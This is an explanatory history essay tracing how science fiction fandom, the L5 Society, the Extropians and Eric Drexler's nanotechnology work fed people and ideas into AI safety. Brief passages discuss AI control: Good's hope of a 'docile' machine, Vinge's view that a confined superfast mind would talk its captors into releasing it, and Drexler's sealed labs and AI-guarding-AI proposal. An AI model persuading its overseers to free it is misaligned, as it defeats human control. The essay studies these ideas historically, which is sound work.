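# How science fiction fandom, space advocacy and mailing lists supplied AI safety with people and ideas

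## The groups involved and what would count as recruitment

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Part of it deals with the risks that advanced AI might escape human control or cause human extinction. Many of the first people to work on these risks had already met through science fiction, campaigns for space colonies, email lists about moving beyond the human body, and futurist conferences, mostly in the United States and mostly between 1975 and 2010. The open question is whether these hobbies and causes produced the field or just happened to include its founders.

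The answer depends partly on what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for defining it broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation, which developed largely among academics with no connection to space advocacy. But they also find that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, to mean work on catastrophic risk from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this usage is unfortunate, but the claim about the field's origins depends on it, so "AI safety" has the narrow sense from here on. The gravest dangers it covers are existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

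The claim has a mild and a strong version. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, gives the mild version, that the work was closely tied to transhumanism between 2000 and 2012 and separated from it between 2013 and 2022 as the subject went mainstream. Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the strong version. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now), and they treat the seven as one bundle, so they count AI safety's origins against it. One can accept the mild version and reject the strong one, because where people met doesn't show whether they are right.

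### Fans, space campaigners and transhumanists

Science fiction fandom is the organised readership of the genre, with clubs, conventions, fan-written stories and amateur magazines. Reading the books does not make someone a member. Fancyclopedia 3's *Fandom*, an entry in an encyclopedia by and about fans, says "You cannot be a fan alone". Fandom began after the first science fiction magazines, in the late 1920s, printed readers' letters with full addresses and the readers started writing to one another. The SF Encyclopedia's *Fandom* puts the first recorded club meeting in New York in December 1929. It estimates that fandom had no more than 500 people at any one time until the 1950s and has grown to over 10,000 since the 1960s, still a tiny fraction of the genre's readers. The typical fan was young, male and technically educated, with many exceptions. Early fans also took part in rocketry,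 radical politics and quasi-utopian experiments, so fandom had a precedent for trying to bring about the futures its members read about.

Space advocacy is campaigning by citizens for human activity and settlement in space. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, finds its potential supporters among people who were stirred by the first spaceflights but had no direct economic or professional stake in the space programme. In December 1972, some of them were on a cruise ship off the coast to watch the last Apollo mission leave for the Moon. The invited speakers included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Ben Bova. Those on board agreed that the existing organisations were failing, but not on what to do about it. The L5 Society began three years later to promote the physicist Gerard O'Neill's designs for space colonies. According to Michaud, it had 9,500 members in the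 mid-1980s, nearly as many as the SF Encyclopedia's rough figure for all of fandom.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits on lifespan, intelligence and the body. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the wish for new capacities is as ancient as the species. The organized movement is recent. The philosopher Max More launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a largely libertarian group, the Extropians, formed around it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates their Extropy Institute to 1990 (other accounts give 1991), their email list to 1991 and their first conferences to 1992.

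Two younger communities appear late in this history. The rationalists, who formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, try to reason better and worry a great deal about AI. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, has been a main source of AI safety's money and staff since the 2010s.

From 1991 on, much of the contact ran through email lists. Any subscriber can write to a list's address, every subscriber receives the message, and the archive usually stays readable for decades. Taking part doesn't require a degree, an introduction or travel. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, most people who considered themselves Extropians had never met another one.

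In October 1997 Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student, told a mailing list that extropianism was roughly transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism. Max More, who had founded the movement, replied that this was misleading because the Extropian Principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea. Within about a day, Bostrom (1997) agreed and apologised to the whole list in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*. Anyone can still read this exchange, but conversations in convention hotels in the 1970s left far fewer records. This makes the later groups look better connected than the earlier ones, even if they were not.

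### The worry is older than the groups

The fear of intelligent machines is older than any of these people. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, evolving much faster than animals or plants, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live quite comfortably. He ended the letter by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how ironic he was being.

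Butler later worked the idea into a novel, *Erewhon*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Alan Turing (1951) suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as they do in *Erewhon*. Turing, a founder of computer science, got this image of machine rule from reading a novel rather than through a club or convention.

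The argument that AI safety later built on came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" that might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The well-known version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes in short steps:

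- Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
- The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His argument depends mostly on the step from "could design better machines" to "explosion". That step requires each gain in ability to outpace the rising difficulty of the next, which the definition alone does not establish. Good favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on doing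 so early.

Five years later, Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers. Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Nobody took up the suggestion, and for some forty years apparently nobody cited the paper for its discussion of superintelligence.

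The first bodies that could count as Good's association are the Extropy Institute, some twenty years later, and the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young autodidact. Neither fits well. The Extropians had many interests besides AI, and the *Timeline of AI safety* gives the Singularity Institute's first stated mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, which is a plan to build the machine. Still, both were organised groups with the question on their agenda, and their members came from the community around *Extropy* magazine rather than from computer science departments.

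AI researchers had noticed the problem too. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field, wrote in 1966 of machines that would improve themselves past human ability. In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control". The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of controlling machines smarter than people in a 1979 book. These were scattered remarks, and no research programme, society or regular meeting followed from them.

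Hobbyists took the question up while most professionals left it alone. Several early AI researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and still showed little interest in its dangers, so a belief that such machines were too remote can't fully explain why the professionals neglected the question.

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, offered a different explanation, at least for writers. He gave the idea its popular name, "technological singularity", which he recalls first using on a panel in 1982, according to an interview in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity*. He followed this with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and set out the idea in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence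 within thirty years, and would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. After that, the new minds would drive progress, including building still better minds, on ever shorter timescales, and human forecasts would stop working.

This overlaps with Good's argument, but Good described how machines would improve, while Vinge cared mostly about how greater-than-human intelligence would limit prediction. The believers who later called themselves Singularitarians tended to merge the two ideas. Vinge allowed that the greater intelligence might come from computer networks, from closer links between people and computers, or from biology. He was also gloomier than Good about control. He thought a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually persuade them to let it out. He also thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a weaker machine,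 and that competitors would have every reason to build a stronger one.

Vinge thought that writers of technically careful science fiction were perhaps the first to feel all this, because their work required them to describe the future in detail. They kept running into "an opaque wall". In his *Omni* piece, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world stays intelligible.

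I. J. Good saw the problem without writing novels, so writing fiction cannot be the only way to notice it, and Vinge was describing his own profession. His account also explains why authors noticed the problem but not why readers organised. Professional and social incentives may explain that better. A researcher gained nothing professionally by dwelling on the danger of thinking machines and might have put off funders, whereas a hobbyist had no career at stake and had friends who enjoyed the subject. This is a guess about motives and is hard to check now.

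### Recruitment or coincidence

A group can pass on people, ideas, money or ways of organising, sometimes one without the others. The clearest case is a person who belonged to the L5 Society or posted to the Extropians list and went on to work on AI risk. Ideas spread more easily, since they can pass in print between people who never meet, as Butler's did. Both the L5 Society and the Extropians liked to talk about memes, which are ideas viewed as copying themselves from mind to mind. Money requires a donor who has had a chance to hear the case for giving it.

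Later groups could learn how to organise from earlier ones. The Committee for the Future, a small pro-space group of 1970, ran lively conferences and drew in many young people, but according to a participant quoted by Michaud it had no mechanism to keep them involved, and it never became a lasting organisation. Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the Extropians list who had founded and funded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute (a nanotechnology group), what their volunteers did, when they incorporated and what their charters contained. He asked this less than eleven months before the Singularity Institute was founded.

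A group recruited someone if contact with it, not just membership, led that person to work on AI risk when they otherwise would not have, or would have started much later. Three tests help distinguish recruitment from coincidence.

Recruitment requires documented contact with the group, such as a dated message, a membership, an attendance list or the person's own account. A shared taste for Asimov is not enough. Fandom is the hardest group to judge, because only a tiny fraction of science fiction readers were ever fans in the strict sense.

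The dates matter because a group cannot have given someone an interest they already had when they joined, though it may still have supplied colleagues, money or a job. Yudkowsky traces his decision to work on the subject to a page of Vinge, so he may already have been committed when he joined the Extropians list.

The most important test of recruitment is whether the person would have come to AI safety anyway. The evidence for this is nearly always the weakest, because people remember what influenced them but not what would have happened without it. People who reached the subject independently offer some guide. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence at some length in a 2004 book, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute) has judged his analysis apparently independent of its own tradition.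 Posner and Good show that a capable person could reach the problem alone. But neither built an organisation around it, which suggests that the groups mattered less for giving people the idea than for helping them find others who shared it.

The seven cases run in rough order of date, and several overlap.

| Dates | Case | Main means of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | L5 Society, drawing on science fiction fandom | Newsletter, local chapters, conferences |
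| 1986 | The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and the Foresight Institute | A book, then conferences |
| 1991 | The Extropians list | Email |
| 1996–2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky: first essay on the Singularity (1996), the SL4 list and the Singularity Institute (2000) | Email, then a research organisation |
| 1998–2005 | Nick Bostrom: World Transhumanist Association (1998), Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005) | A membership body, then a university |
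| 2006 | The first Singularity Summit, with its donors and company founders | Public conference |
| 2009–2010 | LessWrong (2009) and the serial *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010) | Group blog and fan fiction |

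## Science fiction fandom and the L5 Society

In the autumn of 1969, Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who had narrowly missed becoming an astronaut, asked some of his first-year students whether the surface of a planet is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. They calculated that a rotating shell in space, made of ordinary steel, could be several miles across and still hold soil and air while spinning fast enough to imitate gravity. O'Neill continued the calculations at night and at weekends, but for years no peer-reviewed journal would accept his papers, so he lectured at universities instead. The magazine Physics Today finally published an article of his in September 1974.

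In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed pairs of cylinders about four miles wide and 16 miles long, with mirrors to bring in sunlight and farms in separate cylinders outside. The plan depended on building with lunar material, because moving a kilogram to the colony site takes less than 5% as much energy from the Moon as from Earth. The first colony would house 10,000 people and weigh 500,000 tons, of which 98% would come from the Moon. O'Neill put its cost at $30.7 billion, slightly less than the Apollo programme, and its earliest date at 1988. Its residents would build a second colony for at least 100,000 people, and so on.

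Two years earlier, *The Limits to Growth*, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had used a computer model of population, resources, industry, food and pollution to conclude that the Earth could not support current growth much beyond 2100. O'Neill took as his worst case a population that kept growing at nearly 2% a year, multiplying 20,000-fold in about 500 years. He calculated that the asteroids held enough material to house everyone even then. He also expected the colonies to be small, independent and culturally diverse.

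O'Neill soon proposed that the colonists earn income by building satellites to collect sunlight and beam the power to Earth, an idea he took from the engineer Peter Glaser. This was attractive just after the oil crisis of 1973–74. The plan's weak point was the cost of launches, since all of O'Neill's prices assumed that the planned Space Shuttle, or something like it, would make launches cheap.

### From a mailing list to a convention hall

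Keith Henson, an electrical engineer in Tucson, Arizona, got the article from a climbing partner within hours of its reaching the city. Michaud reports that Henson made at least 500 photocopies. When a speaker on space farming dropped out of O'Neill's May 1975 conference at Princeton, Keith and his wife Carolyn took the slot. Henson (1989) admits in *Postmortem on L5* that he cribbed much of their paper from Robert Heinlein's novel *Farmer in the Sky*, and he credits Heinlein with first getting him interested in space.

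At the conference, Gerald Driggers, an aerospace engineer, passed around a sign-up sheet for a newsletter but couldn't follow through. Carolyn Henson combined those names with O'Neill's mailing list, and the new group sent membership forms to everyone on the combined list. The L5 Society incorporated in August 1975, with Keith as its first president. It took its name from one of the points near the Moon's orbit where a colony could stay put with little effort. Its declared aim was to disband at a mass meeting in a space colony. By the end of November it had 126 members.

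According to Michaud, the society's early members included environmentalists, anti-war activists and advocates of utopian communities, many of whom had shown no previous interest in space. The anthropologist Margaret Mead told the L5 News (1975), the society's newsletter, that she would go to a colony, and plan to stay, if it could use experienced people. Some enthusiasts were less welcome. Carolyn Henson had to tell one visitor to the Tucson office that she couldn't turn his pool table into a starship. O'Neill worried about the publicity and kept his distance, and years later he still called the Hensons "those people in Arizona".

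Organised fandom became involved a year later. In September 1976 the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle persuaded Keith Henson to speak at MidAmeriCon, that year's World Science Fiction Convention, in Kansas City. An estimated 1,500 people heard him, about half of the 3,014 attendees reported in Uncanny Magazine's *A Brief History of MidAmeriCon*. The L5 Society's membership rose significantly, and Pournelle called the meeting "the start of L-5 as a viable organization".

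Pournelle had arranged the visit and later helped run the society, so he had some reason to rate the visit highly. Henson gives the convention less weight in his account of 1976, listing it alongside a letter in Playboy by the writer Robert Anton Wilson, promotion by Timothy Leary, and a run of newspaper and magazine articles. Neither Henson nor Michaud says how many people joined in Kansas City. The society had about 3,000 members in 1978, roughly a third of its size in the mid-1980s, so most of its members joined well after the convention.

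But the society kept gaining members through science fiction. Heinlein, whom Henson met in Kansas City, gave it money, letters of support and the use of his name. Pournelle printed its address in his column and in some of his books, and the magazine Analog ran its advertisements. The recruiting letters the society sent in the early 1980s did particularly well with science fiction readers. Many of the people who responded to the advertisements and letters may have read science fiction without taking part in fandom, so fandom may account for only part of this growth.

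Fans also had experience of organising. When the NBC network planned to cancel *Star Trek* in 1968, Bjo and John Trimble took a list of 4,000 names from a science fiction convention and asked each person to write a letter and recruit ten others. NBC got hundreds of thousands of letters and kept the series for another year. The Trimbles came across the L5 Society during a later campaign to name the first Space Shuttle *Enterprise*. In 1980 L5 set up a phone tree of 500 to 700 volunteers who would each call others on a signal from headquarters. The method was much like the Trimbles', but Michaud gives no evidence that L5 copied it from the fans, and other campaigners of the period also used telephone chains.

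### Whether science fiction changes minds

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge surveyed science fiction fans to test the connection between science fiction and support for spaceflight, and found overwhelming support for the space programme. For comparison, his *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002) cites a long-running survey of the American public in which only 7.8% wanted more space funding in 1973 and 10.8% in 1998.

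Fans select themselves, so Bainbridge's student survey is more useful. He asked students how much they liked the television series *Star Trek* and *Battlestar Galactica* and whether they supported spending on space. The two were strongly correlated. He looked for a hidden trait that might explain both, found no evidence of one, and concluded that science fiction works as propaganda for spaceflight. But the influence could still run the other way, because students who already cared about space had a good reason to watch *Star Trek*.

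The effect did not extend to other technology. Bainbridge concluded that science fiction could do very little to prevent hostility to technology, and had "no power to produce favorable attitudes toward technology in general". Another researcher, Robert McWilliams, also found little connection between support for space and attitudes to technology as a whole. These findings make it hard to argue that science fiction led readers to AI by making them enthusiastic about technology in general. Stories about robots could still have increased support for AI, as *Star Trek* apparently did for space, but Bainbridge's finding about spaceflight doesn't show that they did.

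### What the members believed

The society's newsletter was full of calculations. The September issue of the L5 News (1976), published the same month as MidAmeriCon, led with a NASA-sponsored summer study that projected the first solar power satellite would be built between 1992 and 1999. Getting twenty of them running would cost between $102.5 billion and $207.4 billion. The designers of an electromagnetic launcher for lunar soil were confident that it could accelerate its loads at 1,000 times Earth's gravity, but they published a figure of 100 times because O'Neill told them nobody would believe the higher one.

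In the same issue, C. H. Holbrow frankly reviewed the previous year's study, pointing out that the designers had left out microbial ecology and had paid little attention to how a colony would govern itself. Holbrow doubted that any of the designers would recommend building their own design. The society's members were used to arguing in detail, with numbers, about machines that nobody had built.

Space appealed to members largely because it offered a way out of a future of limited growth. In October 1975 six members, including the Hensons, went to a conference on the limits to growth near Houston, which Keith Henson called "the gloom and doom" conference. One of the six, the physicist Peter Vajk, presented a paper on how space colonies would change the computer forecasts. Vajk later said he had naively thought the people there wanted a solution.

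Other members thought about survival over a longer timescale. In a letter in the January 1977 L5 News, William Sauber compared humanity to a dandelion whose seeds must reach other meadows. He wanted to colonise Mars as "a little more insurance" in case the Earth's ecology failed. Sauber was worried about what people now call existential risk, but he was thinking of ecological collapse and the death of the Sun. He mentioned machines only as a means of escape.

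O'Neill called his colonies "the High Frontier", and his followers took the comparison with the American West seriously. They hoped for new land, a fresh start and, in many cases, less government. Surveys found an unusually high percentage of libertarians in the society. When Congressman George Brown told its 1984 conference that the members were 5% Democrat, 5% Republican and 90% anarchist, they cheered. The futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard, who gave the society money, argued in the January 1977 issue for building a base in space soon, while people could still do it freely, because she feared that a "totally controlled society" would later ration what was left on Earth.

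Robert Freitag, a NASA official whom the newsletter interviewed for the same issue, thought they had this backwards. In the largest of O'Neill's colonies, each resident would have a hundred-thousandth of the oxygen available to a person on Earth. Even traces of a contaminant would matter in a sealed colony, so somebody would have to control everything. "It's got to be a dictatorship to start out with," he said. He also pointed out that whoever paid for a colony would choose who lived there. That objection is strong, since O'Neill's first colony would have cost about $5 billion a year, and in the 1970s only a government had spent that much on space.

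The other interview in that issue was with Timothy Leary, the former Harvard psychologist and promoter of LSD. Leary had left prison in the spring of 1976 with a new slogan, SMI²LE, for Space Migration, Intelligence Increase and Life Extension. He called the move into space a genetic imperative, according to *Timothy Leary will speak* (1977), a UC San Diego notice for one of his lectures. In the interview he compared it to a tadpole becoming a frog. In *Space Migration*, he predicted that more than half his readers would be living, working or taking holidays in orbit within a decade or two, and that all of them would be able to live as long as they wanted.

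Leary shared the L5 Society's interests and brought in some of its early members. One of his chapters in *Neuropolitics* first appeared in the society's newsletter, and George Koopman, one of the book's editors, gave the society money. In *Timothy Leary*, Sirius (2013) suggests that Leary may have been the first to put the transhumanist programme together. The Extropians later cared about all three topics in his slogan. But Leary expected intelligence to increase in human nervous systems. His slogan does not cover machines that outthink people, so it anticipates transhumanism much better than AI safety.

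### The campaign against the Moon treaty

The society's one political victory came in 1979. A United Nations committee had spent much of the decade negotiating a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies, with more detailed rules than the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. L5's leaders learned of the draft in the spring of 1978. Eric Drexler, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had been O'Neill's first research assistant, was among those who thought its provisions on natural resources would scare off private investors and delay mining, and that without mining there would be no colonies. They also feared for the colonists' freedom. Keith Henson wrote that the treaty made as much sense as fish setting the terms on which amphibians could colonise the land.

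The committee sent the treaty to the General Assembly in July 1979. L5 had no office in Washington and little idea how to lobby, so the Hensons looked for a professional. Keith had read about Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer fighting the seabed mining provisions of another draft treaty, the Law of the Sea. Ratiner told Carolyn that he could defeat the Moon treaty for about $100,000, and it ended up costing less.

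The society's board was divided. Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was already lost and the money would be better spent elsewhere, and one member, an international lawyer, supported the treaty. The board voted to fight it and hired Ratiner. Members wrote letters and telephoned Congress, while Ratiner briefed a small team, including Drexler and Chris Peterson, who went from office to office on Capitol Hill. Ratiner testified before a House subcommittee chaired by a friend, then gave the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a draft letter to the Secretary of State. In November two senators on that committee, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, wrote to the Secretary urging that the United States not sign. The State Department suspended action, and the country had still not signed when Michaud wrote in 1986.

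Michaud (1986) gives the main reasons for the success in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his book. The society had more powerful allies. The Moon and seabed treaties both dealt with resources that no country owned, and members of Congress who opposed the Moon treaty mostly wanted to avoid a precedent for the seabed. Thomas Heppenheimer, an early L5 activist, called the society "the tail on a very large dog". The campaign also asked the government to reject a treaty, which cost taxpayers nothing, and hardly anyone outside a small group of lawyers and academics was defending it.

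L5's other campaigns support this reading. Its leaders believed they had helped save a Jupiter probe in 1977, but most of the congressional staff and officials Michaud interviewed thought L5's influence was marginal at best. In 1980 L5 tried, without a strong ally, to restore $5.5 million in funding for studies of solar power satellites, and failed.

Still, the society's members noticed the treaty early and paid a lobbyist to work on it, which the mining interests had not done. Ratiner also found their presence useful, because he could say he spoke for citizens with a principle at stake rather than for companies. Drexler and Peterson, who both reappear in the next stage of this history, gained practical experience of Washington.

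### Growth, dilution and merger

The defeat over solar power did more harm than the treaty victory did good. Colonies were supposed to pay for themselves by selling electricity, and without that they had no obvious source of income. Driggers, who became president in November 1979, steered the society towards a nearer goal, a space station, and the society mentioned colonies less often in its literature. Membership kept growing anyway, helped by publicity from the treaty and by the recruiting letters.

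Henson thought the change of goal was a serious mistake. He argued in 1989 that a government station with a few astronauts appeals mildly to many people, while even a remote chance of going into space themselves makes a few people work extremely hard. The change also left L5 doing the same job as the National Space Institute, a more respectable group, and competing with it for money. The two merged in the later 1980s to form the National Space Society. Henson complained that by 1989 its membership was sinking between expensive recruitment drives and volunteers were scarce.

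Evidence from the middle of this period doesn't fit his story well. In 1984, four years after the change of direction, L5 had over 70 chapters, and its vice-president Mark Hopkins estimated that 300 members were volunteering at least 20 hours a week. The society may have lost its original purpose while it still had many volunteers. Henson was also mourning the organisation he had founded, and the National Space Society's own magazine had rejected his essay. The essay reached the public because Henry Spencer, a reader at the University of Toronto, posted it to an online discussion group about space.

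### Henson's theory of recruitment

In September 1985 Henson offered a general theory of what had happened to him and his friends in an L5 News article, "Memes, L-5, and the Religion of the Space Colonies". According to Michaud's summary, Henson described the space colony idea as a meme with religious characteristics. He argued that such a meme loses its intense hold on people over time, especially when its promises are far from reality. He used this to explain why L5 had drifted from the goal of living in space to supporting space programmes in general.

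Henson (1988), in *Memes, Meta-Memes and Politics*, explains the reasoning at more length. Memes that make people eager to spread them become common, whether or not they do those people any good. People are open to memes because they have always had to learn from one another, and because the brain invents explanations even when it has too little information. Henson also thought some beliefs spread in hard times much as diseases spread among the hungry.

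His own example is a prank. In 1960 he had to state his religion on a registration card at the University of Arizona, and soon he was writing "Druid". His friends copied him, then other students did, and Reformed and Zen Druids appeared. By his account, about 20% of students claimed to be Druids at the peak in the late 1960s. Then the university dropped the question for four years, new students no longer picked up the joke from older ones, and it died out.

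According to the theory, the gloom of *The Limits to Growth* had made people receptive to L5's ideas, and O'Neill's article then infected them. Henson says he can't prove that the gloom had this effect. The theory also explains little unless it can predict which ideas will spread, and he concedes that calling the successful ones infectious is circular. The anthropologist Stephen Thompson had also made the comparison with religion, mockingly calling O'Neill the "prophet" of a revitalisation movement, a deliberate effort to build a more satisfying culture. The comparison is more striking from Henson, a founder of L5, who remembered the 1975 conference as an "almost religious" experience and did not regret it.

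Henson's description of himself fits the theory less well. He writes that he was "actively seeking infection" when the article arrived. He had already read Heinlein, wanted to go into space and was worried about resources. Hopkins had looked for a way to travel faster than light while still at school, and Drexler was thinking about large-scale industry in space before he had heard of O'Neill. Judging by the dates, these men did not get their interest from the article or the society, which instead gave them colleagues and something to do. Hopkins, who did most of the economic work for O'Neill's 1975 summer study, said it changed his life. The environmentalists and utopians who had never cared about space are better candidates for conversion, but Michaud says little about what became of them.

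There is little record of the L5 Society discussing AI. No title in the National Space Society's index of selected L5 News articles from the 1980s mentions artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who later wrote about machines overtaking people, appears in the index once, in March 1983, as co-author of an article on launching payloads with a rocket and an orbiting cable. Drexler appears repeatedly, mostly for articles on asteroids and light sails, and then in late 1984 for "Space and Advanced Technology". In his 1989 essay, Henson still hoped for solar power satellites, but he now described them as something to try before "reaching the holy grail of nanotechnology", Drexler's subject.

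## Eric Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Drexler worked with O'Neill on a prototype of the electromagnetic launcher for lunar soil and served on the L5 Society's board, according to Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, a review of Patrick McCray's history of the two men. He came to nanotechnology through his interest in solar sails, sheets of reflective film that sunlight pushes through space. The sails need extremely thin metal films, and working out how to make them led him to consider new methods of manufacturing in general. In 1981 he published a technical paper proposing that engineers redesign proteins, the working parts of living cells, until they could position molecules with atomic precision. Five years later he wrote a popular book on the idea and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson, his colleague from the Moon treaty campaign, to prepare people for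 what the book described.

### Building with molecules

Drexler begins *Engines of Creation* with the example of coal and diamond, which are both carbon but differ in how their atoms are arranged. He argues that all technology so far, from flint axes to microchips, has moved atoms in bulk. He used the word "nanotechnology" for technology that would handle molecules individually.

He argued from biology that this was possible. Every living cell contains ribosomes, tiny machines that build proteins from instructions in RNA. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins first, then use those to make tougher machines, and eventually build "assemblers" that could make almost anything the laws of nature allow. Some assemblers would also be able to copy themselves. These replicators would make goods very cheap, since a few could soon become billions.

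The book promised cheap spacecraft, machines that repair cells and reverse ageing, and powerful artificial intelligence. These are close to the three goals in Timothy Leary's slogan, except that Drexler expected much of the new intelligence to be in machines.

Drexler later named his method exploratory engineering. The engineer takes materials and forces that science already understands, designs a device that today's tools can't make, and calculates whether it would work. If it would, something at least that good is possible. O'Neill had reasoned about space colonies in the same way. The method doesn't predict when anyone will build the device. In its own history, the Foresight Institute says it is confident that competition will push important technologies to the limits of physical law, but not confident about how, when or at what cost this will happen.

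Protein design shows the method at its best. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a natural protein chain would fold, and some had given up hope of designing proteins soon. Drexler replied that engineers had an easier task than scientists, because they could choose chains that fold predictably and ignore the rest. But a device can obey every known physical law even if there is no practical way to build it, and a forecast without a date is hard to refute. The method is also riskier for AI, because engineers have well-tested laws for steel and chemical bonds, and in 1986 nobody had anything comparable for minds.

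### Thinking machines and how to survive them

Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when the book came out, and Marvin Minsky wrote its foreword. The chapter on thinking machines separates AI that can do engineering, which mostly interested Drexler, from AI that can pass for a person in conversation. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had evolved winning fleets for a naval war game. Drexler thought that automated engineers might eventually work a million times faster than human ones. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but Drexler was more interested in what the machines would build than in how they would improve themselves.

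Drexler also warned that intelligent machines and assemblers able to copy themselves "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth", in a passage that Baum (2003) quotes in *Nanotechnology*. One threat, which he called the "gray goo problem", was an accident in which replicators consumed the living world. Governments have always needed workers and soldiers, and he also feared that a totalitarian state that no longer needed either might get rid of most of its population.

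Drexler thought that bans on nanotechnology and AI research would fail. A ban in the democracies alone would let a dictatorship take the lead. Negotiators of a worldwide ban would find no natural place to draw a line, because ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to nanotechnology and AI in small, profitable steps. Inspectors could also never be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough. He also doubted that a balance of power would hold, because a lag of a single day could be fatal.

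People still make most of these arguments about AI. The one about the basement has held up least well, because companies have needed huge data centres to train the strongest models, which are much easier to find than a hobbyist's computer.

His alternative was for the democracies to keep their lead, reassure their rivals through openness, and use the time to develop defences. He proposed several safeguards:

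- Limited assemblers would make only products that had passed a public safety review.
- Sealed laboratories would let anyone experiment safely. The work space would be no wider than a human hair, inside layers of sensors and an explosive charge that would destroy the contents if anyone broke in.
- The first developers would destroy the records of how they had built the first assemblers, to slow down anyone trying to repeat the work.
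- "Active shields", automated defences something like an immune system, would eventually hunt down dangerous replicators.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, credits the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators. Some of these safeguards transfer badly to AI. Drexler designed the sealed laboratory to let information out and keep objects in, which works for a microscopic machine that can only consume its surroundings but would do little against the kind of mind Vinge worried about, which escapes by talking to the people confining it.

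Drexler suggested that "AI systems can control AI systems", by analogy with police forces, courts and white blood cells. He noted that in those cases attackers and defenders are similar kinds of thing, and that the defenders outnumber the attackers and are on home ground. The analogy is less reassuring if the AI systems doing the guarding are untrustworthy.

Magazines sold on newsstands carried the warnings to people with no connection to the L5 Society. The roboticist Moravec (1986) reviewed the book for MIT's magazine Technology Review. The following year COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home computer users, ran an editorial on artificial thinking "far deeper and faster than the human mind can fathom" and on replicators that might make human muscle and mind irrelevant.

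### The argument with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". This is unusually clear evidence that a book drew someone into a field, although the field was nanotechnology, not AI safety. By 2001 Smalley was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible, and in 2003 he and Drexler debated the question in letters published in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

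Smalley originally objected that to place one atom precisely, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it. There isn't room for that many manipulators, or "fingers", because they are made of atoms too. The atom being placed might also stick to the finger holding it. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would push together reactive molecules, whose own bonds keep most of their atoms in place, and he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

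Smalley objected that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials of modern industry. If the machines worked without water, he wrote, they would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and arms would bring each molecule to a chosen spot at a chosen angle, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter Smalley told Drexler, "You are still in a pretend world". He said that simply pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably very short.

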